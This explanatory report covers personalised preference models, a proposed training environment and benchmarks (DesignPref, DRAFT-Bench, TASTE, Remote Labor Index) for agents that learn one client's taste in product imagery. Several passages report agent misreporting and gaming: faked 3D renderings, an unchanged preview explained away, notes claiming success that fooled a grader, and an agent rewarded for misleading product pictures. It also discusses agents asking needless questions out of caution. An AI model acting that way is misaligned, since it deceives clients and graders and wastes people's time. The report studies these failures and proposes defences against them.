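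### Predicting one client's verdict

A preference model predicts how much someone will like a piece of work. Most learn a single shared taste from many people. A personalised model adds a small part for each person, which it can learn from far fewer examples.

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) shows why a model needs to learn individual preferences. Twenty designers each compared the same 600 pairs of app screens, giving 12,000 judgments. Two designers picked the same screen only 62% of the time. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some preferred dark screens and others light ones, and they differed on how much a screen should contain.

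The researchers then trained models to predict each designer's choices:

| Model | Judgments it learned from | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| General model of screen quality | None from these designers | 55.1% |
| One model for everyone | 360, drawn from all 20 designers | 56.7% |
| One model for everyone | 7,200, from all 20 designers | 57.5% |
| A separate model for each designer | 360, from that designer | 60.2% |

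A designer's own judgments were more useful than 20 times as many judgments from the whole group. But 60% accuracy is close to a coin toss, and an agent that relied on such a model would often choose the wrong picture. The designers may also have differed in experience. The 2025 paper calls them professionals, but a follow-up using the same judgments says they ranged from students who had taken a design course to people with design jobs.

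That follow-up, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, needs only eight comparisons from a new person. It treats the person as a mixture of earlier people and updates the mixture after each answer:

> new weight of an earlier person ∝ old weight × probability that they would have given this answer

Suppose two earlier clients start with equal weight as possible matches for the shop's owner, who then picks a bright children's plate. If the first client would have picked that plate 80% of the time and the second 30%, the first client's weight rises from 50% to 73% (0.8 / 1.1). The method chooses each comparison to reveal as much as possible about which earlier client the new one resembles.

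Eight answers raised accuracy only from 61.1% to 62.1%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from the shared taste. Results looked better when 12 new people compared newly made screens. The screens this model selected won 60% of their comparisons, compared with 51% for screens that a judge model selected using each person's written description of their taste. But Peng and colleagues didn't test selection by shared taste alone, so the eight answers may not be the reason for the higher win rate.

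With more comparisons per person, the personal part can do more. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, score every picture on 50 visual dimensions and learn how much each person cares about each one:

> liking = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + … + weight₅₀ × score₅₀
>
> each weight = the average person's weight + this person's difference
>
> P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(liking of A − liking of B))

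In a made-up example with only two dimensions, picture A scores 0.2 for warmth and 0.8 for props, and picture B scores 0.9 and 0.1. With average weights of 1 for warmth and 0.5 for props, the model gives A a 41% chance of winning. If the owner cares more about props, with a weight of 2, A's chance rises to 67%.

The researchers tested this on choices that 631 people had made between generated pictures. For people with 31 to 60 earlier comparisons, the model predicted 77% of new choices correctly, versus at most 69% when everyone had the same weights. Pictures made with the personal weights beat ordinary ones 63% of the time. A shop could supply a few dozen comparisons in a year, since each rejected picture and its accepted replacement form a pair.

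Predicting taste is harder when people disagree. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected 70,000 ratings of about 5,000 generated pictures. They tested their model on pairs of pictures that different people had ranked in opposite orders. A model of average taste can do no better than 50% on these pairs. Their model was right 61% of the time for people it had learned from, but only 55% for new people who had each rated a few pictures.

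They also used the model to rewrite image prompts for six people whose preferences it had learned. Under the standard Elo formula, their published scores imply that people would choose a picture made for them over one made for somebody else about 54% of the time, so personalizing the prompts made a real but small difference.

For text, *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives each person a set of weights, but applies them to scoring functions that everyone shares. It trains the starting weights so that a few comparisons are enough to adapt them, with extra emphasis on people whose taste is hard to learn. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a small part of the model itself. Each past choice raises the future scores of texts that share features with the chosen text and lowers the scores of those that share features with the rejected one.

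In one of Wang and colleagues' tests with simulated users, a shared model predicted 50% of the users' choices correctly. A model that read the user's past choices in its prompt scored 53%, Cai's method 70% and Wang's 75%. In another test with more varied users, Wang's method scored only 61%.

The personal part can take other forms. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes using a short numerical code for each person instead of a separate add-on to the model. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that first works out a person's criteria in words. One advantage of words is that a shop owner can read and correct them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), the model infers a range of possible tastes from a few examples. An agent could use that range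 to decide when to show a sample.

### A training environment for recurring work

The training environment below is a proposal that combines parts of these methods, and its numbers are invented. It would let an agent practise all three skills with the same client over a year.

Each simulated client has about a dozen hidden standards, each with a scope, an approver, and a rule for how the client can reveal it. The client can state some standards when asked, can judge others only from pictures, and hasn't yet decided on a few. Clients also differ, so no single guess suits them all.

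A year consists of 12 monthly jobs of 40 pictures each, and every month follows the same steps:

1. The client sends a brief, which gets shorter as the year goes on.
2. The agent reads its client record and may ask questions or show samples.
3. The agent delivers the pictures, and the client accepts, edits, comments on or rejects each one.
4. The agent revises its client record, which is all it can carry into the next month.

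New products arrive during the year, at least one standard changes, and some requests apply only once. The reward uses the same costs as the plant-pot example:

> reward = 5 × pictures accepted in the end − 5 × pictures corrected − 10 × questions − 15 × pairs of samples

Consider the first three months with a client who wants props with plant pots but not with vases. One agent guesses, and the other starts by showing a plant pot with props and without:

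| Month | The agent that guesses | Its reward | The agent that shows samples | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves out props, and the client corrects all 40 pictures | 0 | Shows one pair, then gets all 40 right | 185 |
| 2 | Adds props to everything, including ten vases | 150 | Gets all 40 right | 200 |
| 3 | Gets all 40 right | 200 | Gets all 40 right | 200 |
| Total | | 350 | | 585 |

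An agent needs to train with more than one client. If only 30% of simulated clients want props, and guessing works perfectly with the rest, the guessing agent averages 525 (0.30 × 350 + 0.70 × 600). Showing samples earns 585 if the client always judges them correctly, so its advantage over guessing shrinks from 235 to 60. An agent trained only with clients who don't want props would learn to skip the samples.

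The developer can use CLEAT's comparison to work out which action led to the reward. The environment returns to the start of a month, runs the rest of the year with and without the samples, and compares the totals. This gives the agent credit for savings in later months. Mehri and colleagues' reward for complete notes could help train the agent to keep records.

### How the training could go wrong

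**The agent may adapt to how the simulated user replies.** In CIGAsk's training, GPT-4o played the user. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a much smaller model, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and it asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. The small model's reply matched what the user meant in only one of the eight cases they checked by hand, so the agent had probably learned that asking didn't help. A simulated client who always replies promptly and correctly could instead teach the agent to ask a busy owner too many questions.

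The developer should therefore use several models to play clients, and have some of them ignore questions, answer wrongly or say "up to you". Testing the agent on a type of client kept out of training shows whether it can cope with unfamiliar clients. The developer also needs to check the simulated clients against real ones.

**A model may guess average taste.** If 60% of clients like a bright look, a model that always predicts "bright" will be right 60% of the time while ignoring the individual client. To expose this, Wang and colleagues reversed a user's past choices, so that every rejected text became a chosen one, and gave them to models that read such choices in the prompt. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. With their own method, 78% changed.

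A developer can run the same test on the shop's agent by swapping the approved and rejected pictures. The agent's predictions about taste should mostly change, but it should still expect the client to reject a pot with the wrong lid. Training should also include many pictures that one simulated client accepts and another rejects, because an agent that learns only average taste can't predict both verdicts.

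**The agent may ask questions just to be safe.** If the example above had no penalty for questions, an agent that asked eight every month and got every picture right would earn 600, more than the 585 for showing samples. With a penalty of 10 per question, it earns only 360. Needless questions can also make the work worse. In CIGAsk, the model that always asked first scored lower than the one that never asked.

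The remedy is to penalize the agent for each question and to include plenty of months in which nothing is missing. The penalty should be based on how real clients behave, such as how often they leave questions unanswered. If it is too high, the agent will stop asking. CLEAT's rule of asking only when the predicted value is above zero works only if the score includes this penalty.

**An agent trained on a client's approval may please the client at the expense of the client's goals.** The nearest evidence comes from models that optimize for an automatic score. Maerten and colleagues used two general measures of picture quality to improve image prompts. People liked the resulting pictures less than the originals, and the published Elo scores imply that they would choose the new pictures only 42% of the time with one measure and 37% with the other. The pictures had drifted towards an oversaturated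 "AI look". A client's approval is a better guide than those measures, but an agent could exploit it too.

Suppose the owner likes pictures that exaggerate the mugs' size. The agent gets a reward of 200 for 40 such pictures if the owner accepts them all. If it shows the true size and the owner sends six back for other changes, it gets 170. The reward therefore favours the misleading pictures, although customers will return the mugs.

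The developer can prevent this with a check before approval, as in the reward for CLARITI. The environment records each product's true size, colour and parts, and a picture that misrepresents them earns nothing even if the client accepts it. The misleading batch then earns 0 and the honest one still earns 170. This check should cover only facts about the product and harm to other people. If it also covered taste, the agent would learn to overrule decisions that belong to the client.

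## Testing whether an agent has learned the client's standards

Suppose a trained agent takes over the homeware shop's monthly order and the owner accepts 34 of its first 40 pictures. The agent may have learned the owner's standards from the client record, or it may just make pictures that most homeware shops would accept. To distinguish the two, a test has to have the client judge the pictures and compare the result with what a competent stranger would have achieved. Each of the main published tests does only part of this.

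### Design briefs from the first question to the final file

*DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) comes closest to the shop's situation. It tested two agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, on 35 design briefs for work such as brand identities, packaging, online shop images and print files. Four of the briefs came in three versions (with no extra material, with reference material and with a personalised context), which makes 43 conditions. In the longer tasks, a script supplied the client's feedback after each delivery.

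Structural checks tested whether the right files existed, opened, and had the right size and format. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then assessed whether the work followed the brief and the feedback. The flags in the table cover the 32 core conditions, which exclude 11 tasks adapted from public sources.

| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions completed | 43 of 43 | 35 of 43 |
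| Full marks on structural checks | 32 of 32 | 28 of 28 |
| Judge model flagged a violated requirement | 13 of 32 | 5 of 28 |
| The same, for the 28 conditions both completed | 11 | 5 |
| Matched the customer's preference | 20 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Passed the separate intake test | 36 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Every scored core run got full marks for structure, but the judge model found that many of them violated requirements. In one task, the client wanted a larger title and a mark moved to a new place. Astra returned a preview byte-for-byte identical to the original and explained that something already occupied the new place. The file passed the structural checks because it was the right type and size.

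The flags are not confirmed failures, because no designer has checked them. In another task, the brief called for six finished images once the client picked a campaign direction. After the client picked one, Astra only revised its concept board, but the judge model treated the images as not yet due and didn't flag the set as incomplete. Claude made all six images, labelled one as provisional because a product photo was missing, and was flagged for an incomplete set.

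The judge model could also be inconsistent. In a small trial with revised rules, it scored the same work 59 out of 100 in one presentation and 89 in another. When Pan and Wang deleted an agent's finished images but left its notes claiming success, an earlier judge still gave 5 out of 5. A replacement that saw only the delivered work and independent facts about the files gave 0. A test of the shop's agent should likewise keep the agent's notes away from whoever grades the pictures.

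### What the design results leave open

The preference result looks like the most useful one for the shop. It comes from tasks based on 99designs, a marketplace where designers compete for a client's project. But Pan and Wang don't report how many designs the agents had to choose from. A result of 20 out of 60 would be no better than guessing if there were three options, but twice as good as guessing if there were six.

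Four of the briefs have a personalised version, which might show whether knowing more about a client helps. On the points that the judge model could award, Astra averaged 0.54 across these briefs with no extra material and 0.59 with the personalised context. Claude averaged 0.66 in both cases. With only four briefs and one run of each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The intake test measured how well agents ask questions. It had 40 scenarios, including hotel photographs that needed retouching and a poster for the opening of a ski season. Each scenario had seven facts the agent might need, four of them critical, and a simulated customer who gave at most eight replies. The customer revealed a fact only when the agent asked about it:

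> coverage = facts the agent drew out by asking / facts missing from the opening request
>
> success = coverage of at least 80% within eight replies, with every critical fact included

An agent that draws out six of seven missing facts has 86% coverage. It passes if the seventh fact is minor and fails if the fact is critical. Facts the customer volunteers don't count.

Average coverage was 99% for Astra and 98% for Claude, far higher than in the coding tests of whether agents ask questions. But these customers had a fixed answer to every relevant question, so the result doesn't show that an agent can draw out a tacit standard. Claude succeeded in 18 of the original 20 scenarios and Astra in 17. Astra succeeded in all 19 of the later scenarios that both completed, and Claude in 16.

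Pan and Wang ran intake and design on separate tasks and never used the intake answers to make anything, so they can't say whether better questions lead to work that a client accepts. They propose giving one agent three briefs for the same job, one vague, one filled out by questions and one complete, then comparing the deliveries.

The setup also prevents a fair ranking of the two models. Codex came with an image generator, while Claude Code had to produce its visuals by writing code. All eight of Claude's failures were first turns that ran past the 60-minute limit. Its median first turn took 41 minutes and Astra's took 16, so a longer limit might have changed the completion rates. Because of the timeouts, Claude's count of flags leaves out four core conditions.

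### Why a panel of designers is not the client

Replacing the judge model with designers would help, but designers often disagree. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten professional designers, in two panels of five, to compare graphics from four image generators. One panel judged style, including mood, colour harmony and typography. The other judged how well each picture followed its description, for instance whether the requested text appeared correctly. The study used nine criteria, including an overall preference for each panel, and 80 prompts for each criterion.

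Agreement between two designers runs from −1 to 1 on this measure, called Kendall's tau:

> tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

Agreement between designers averaged 0.10 for colour harmony and 0.22 for correct text. This means that two designers put a pair of pictures in the same order 55% of the time for colour harmony and 61% for text, compared with 50% by chance. People agree about as much when they rate films. The designers share some taste, but one designer's preferences are a poor predictor of another's.

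Existing judge models barely picked up that shared taste. Zhu and colleagues measured how often each system chose the same picture as the panel's majority:

| Who or what is choosing | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| Nine existing systems | 50% to 54% |
| Small model trained on the designers' choices | 61% |
| One designer from the panel | 74% |

Six of the nine systems were general models that process images and text, and the other three were built to score generated images. The general models often chose by position. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the two pictures, the models picked the same side again in 44% to 87% of pairs. When a model chose the same picture in both orders, its choice matched the majority 55% to 66% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders is therefore an easy way to find verdicts to discard. The largest of these models had about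 33 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better.

The figure of 74% for a single designer is generous, because each designer's own vote helps to form the majority. The panel split 5–0 on 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting a tie as half a match, gives:

> 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

The last term is low because, in a 3–2 split, the other four designers are tied for each designer in the majority, and most of the other four disagree with each designer in the minority.

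The shop's owner isn't on the panel either, so 60% is the better guide to how often the owner would agree with it. If a judge model matches the panel 61% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the owner's taste, it will match the owner only about half the time:

> 0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.40 = 52%

A larger panel would make the majority view more stable but wouldn't bring it closer to this owner's judgment. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that the designers split into groups with opposing tastes, and they explain the disagreement as individual noise around a weak shared taste. Some of that noise may be stable personal taste, since Peng and colleagues predicted a designer's choices better from that designer's own judgments than from judgments pooled across designers.

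Professional judgment is still useful for testing general quality. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), for example, 12 designers made 1,019 blind comparisons, each time choosing the set of designs they would hand to the client. No client confirmed their choices, and Zhu and colleagues also leave out brand consistency, which is a large part of what the shop wants from a regular supplier.

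For the shop, programs can check size and format. A judge model can check for a lid or a misspelled caption if someone has measured the model's error rate. The owner has to decide whether a scene looks lived in.

### Clients who change their minds during the work

Feedback in *DRAFT-Bench* followed a script, but a real client may change their mind without saying so. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) included such changes in Drift-Bench++, a test made from online shopping and customer service tasks. The simulated user starts with a request that is vague, incomplete or wrong, and has limited patience. Each question uses up some of that patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When too little is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows.

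The user's wishes can change as their patience runs down, or because a question from the agent makes them reconsider, as when a question about colour leads them to want a different one. The user doesn't state the new wish in full, so the agent has to find it out. The table shows success rates for an agent that never asks questions and for the best method on each measure, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

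| Tasks | All tasks: never asks | All tasks: best method | After a change: never asks | After a change: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 53% | 58% | 46% | 53% |
| Retail service | 50% | 72% | 33% | 62% |
| Airline service | 47% | 59% | 29% | 41% |

Asking helped most in retail service, where the agent changes records such as orders. In shopping it helped much less.

Zhang and colleagues also separate earned successes, in which the agent drew out everything the user had left unsaid, from inferred successes, in which it did not. With one method, 5% of shopping tasks were earned successes and 36% were inferred ones. The shop needs to make the same distinction for its agent, because an agent that leaves the lid off a pot by luck in one job may add one in the next. The shop's agent, however, can also earn a success by finding the standard in approved work.

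Misunderstandings like these also occur in real use. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions on a working agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judge models agreed, 24% had a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the user wanted. Those sessions took the agent more steps and got lower ratings.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle feedback in the programs that professionals use to edit images, video, sound and 3D scenes. Of its 538 tasks, 152 involved a simulated user who answered questions, interrupted the work or asked for changes after delivery. GPT-5.4 completed 28% of these 152, and Kimi K2.6 26%. Both did best when the user gave specific corrections to finished work. Interruptions were harder because the agent had to change its plan without losing what it had already done. Tasks that required a clarifying question had the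 lowest success rates.

On a subset of the interactive tasks, Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 27% of single attempts but solved 39% of the tasks at least once in six attempts. A test that runs each task only once can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are probably out of date.

Every task in Drift-Bench++ and DeskCraft has a correct result that a program can check. Neither test gives the agent a year of one person's approved work, so an agent could score well on both without being able to learn a client's taste.

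### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance work that clients paid for. It has 240 projects from 23 kinds of work, which took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its delivery with the professional's. The main score is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

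The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the July scores as 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to it, but its score would still have been 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Newer models, including the two in *DRAFT-Bench*, would probably score higher.

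Automatic graders overrated the same work. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that graders adjusted to fit older models gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, though they ranked the agents in roughly the right order. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. Automatic criticism did help the same agents while they worked. A second agent opened each delivery, checked it against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent it back for changes.

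Three people judge each project. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports 94.4% agreement for the automation rate. That seems far better than the agreement between the designers in *TASTE*, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

The evaluators ask whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The shop's owner is harder to satisfy and may reject a good picture because the light comes from the right. Brand and Burnham (2026) also point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and relatively self-contained. The shop's April order, however, depends on what happened in March. An agent that did well on the Remote Labor Index would be a promising new supplier, but the owner would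 still have to find out whether it improves with experience.

### How far simulated clients resemble people

A test that runs for a simulated year needs many clients, so language models will have to simulate most of them. Zhang and colleagues tried to vary their simulated users by giving each of them one of five decision-making styles, such as avoidant or spontaneous. Independent judges could distinguish the styles using only the messages, which shows that the users differ from one another but not that they behave like people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scripted users can't capture how varied and unpredictable real clients are.

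The studies of CIPHER and of Hahn and colleagues' image agent used both simulated and real people. In both studies, real people preferred the same methods as the simulated users, but the benefits looked smaller. This is only suggestive, because the measures differ. Similarly, automatic graders on the Remote Labor Index ranked agents roughly correctly but got their success rates wrong. Developers can probably use simulated clients to choose between two versions of an agent, but they shouldn't promise the shop the acceptance rate that a simulated client produced.

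Simulated clients also tend to notice every fault, whereas the owner may publish a picture without looking closely or reject one because a customer complained that morning. If the same language model plays the client and runs the agent, they may share habits that no real client has.

A developer can check a simulated client by having it judge work that the real client has already judged. The homeware shop's owner rejected about 61 of last year's 480 pictures. A simulated owner that accepted everything would match 87% of those decisions but be useless, so the developer should count correctly predicted rejections separately. The simulation should also leave about as many questions unanswered as the owner does and write comments as short as the owner's. The developer has to run this check on work from months that weren't used to build the simulation.

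### One brief for two clients

The proposed test gives an agent the same brief twice, each time with a different client's history. The two clients run similar shops and share most of their standards but differ on four. For example, one might want plant pots shown with props, while the other wants each pot shown alone. Each history covers a year of briefs, deliveries, approvals and corrections.

The agent then receives an identical order for 40 new products from each client, in separate sessions. The products must be new so that the agent can't reuse an old picture. Both clients judge both batches without knowing which one the agent made for them:

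> effect of learning = acceptance of pictures made for this client − acceptance of pictures made for the other client

If a client accepts 32 of the 40 pictures made for them and 20 of the 40 made for the other client, the effect is 30 percentage points. An agent that ignores the histories will score about zero, however attractive its pictures are. The maximum depends on how much the two clients differ, so the tester also needs to measure it by running an agent that has been told every standard.

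Real clients can take part only if each agrees to let the other shop see work based on its standards. Two direct competitors probably shouldn't take part together, because the pictures could reveal plans for new products.

### Coincidences and a standard that changes

Each history should also contain patterns that have nothing to do with the client's standards. Suppose every approved table scene in one history includes a grey napkin because the photographer had no other. An agent that turns this into a rule will keep adding the napkin, and the client, who doesn't care, will keep accepting the pictures. The mistake won't affect the acceptance rate until the shop orders pictures of a grey bowl, which disappears against the cloth. The test therefore needs a few orders in which following the false rule spoils the picture.

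The agent also needs evidence to recognise the coincidence, such as an email in which the photographer apologises for having only one napkin, or a few approved scenes without that napkin. If nothing in the history separates a habit from a standard, the agent should mark the pattern as an open question in the client record, and the tester should count that as correct. Some equally common patterns must be real standards, or an agent could score well by dismissing every pattern it finds.

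In the third month of the test, half the clients start rejecting a background they used to accept, while the other clients' standards stay the same. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses a similar design for sales. An agent makes offers to 24 simulated customers with hidden preferences, and 12 of them change what they value partway through.

In the new test, clients who change a standard don't announce it, but they do correct the pictures. The tester counts how many batches the agent delivers before it follows the new standard. With the other clients, the tester counts how often the agent drops a standard that still applies. An agent that rewrites its client record after every rejection would adapt quickly to the first group but often drop valid standards with the second.

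### Scoring the test

The tester records how many pictures the client accepts first time, what the corrections cost and how many questions the agent asks. PROSE's developers pointed out that the amount of editing is a noisy measure of correction cost, so with real clients it is better to record the minutes they spend on corrections. The invented example below uses the costs from the plant-pot order, 5 for each corrected picture and 10 for each question. The first five rows are monthly averages for one client over a six-month test.

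| | No history at the start | Own client's history | Other client's history | Told every standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted first time, out of 40 | 24 | 32 | 20 | 38 |
| Correction cost | 80 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Questions asked | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of questions | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total cost | 110 | 50 | 110 | 10 |
| Coincidences treated as rules, out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Batches delivered before following the changed standard | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

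The agent with the right history achieves 60% of the possible saving:

> (110 − 50) / (110 − 10) = 60%

The agent with the wrong history has the same total as the one with no history, but it asks two fewer questions a month and gets four more pictures wrong. An owner who hates interruptions might prefer it. The tester should publish all the rows as well as the total, so that a client can weigh questions and mistakes differently.

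To find out whether the agent's questions help, the tester can repeat a month from the same starting point with questions switched off. This links the questions asked at intake to the work delivered, which *DRAFT-Bench* doesn't do. If acceptance stays at 32 pictures without the monthly question, asking it wastes the owner's time.

The test also needs enough clients. Forty pictures from one order aren't 40 separate pieces of evidence, because a single misunderstanding can spoil them all. Suppose the effect of learning varies between clients with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 30 clients, the margin of error is about 7 points (1.96 × 20 / √30), but with five it is about 18 points or more. The agent should also attempt each job several times, since agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

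Developers could run most of these tests with simulated clients and then repeat the main comparison with a few real shops. Approval without comment doesn't show whether a real owner looked at the pictures carefully. With the owners' agreement, the tester can add two pictures to each batch that break a standard the owner has already confirmed, for example by showing a pot with a lid it doesn't ship with. If an owner approves both, the tester shouldn't count that batch as evidence that the agent has learned anything.
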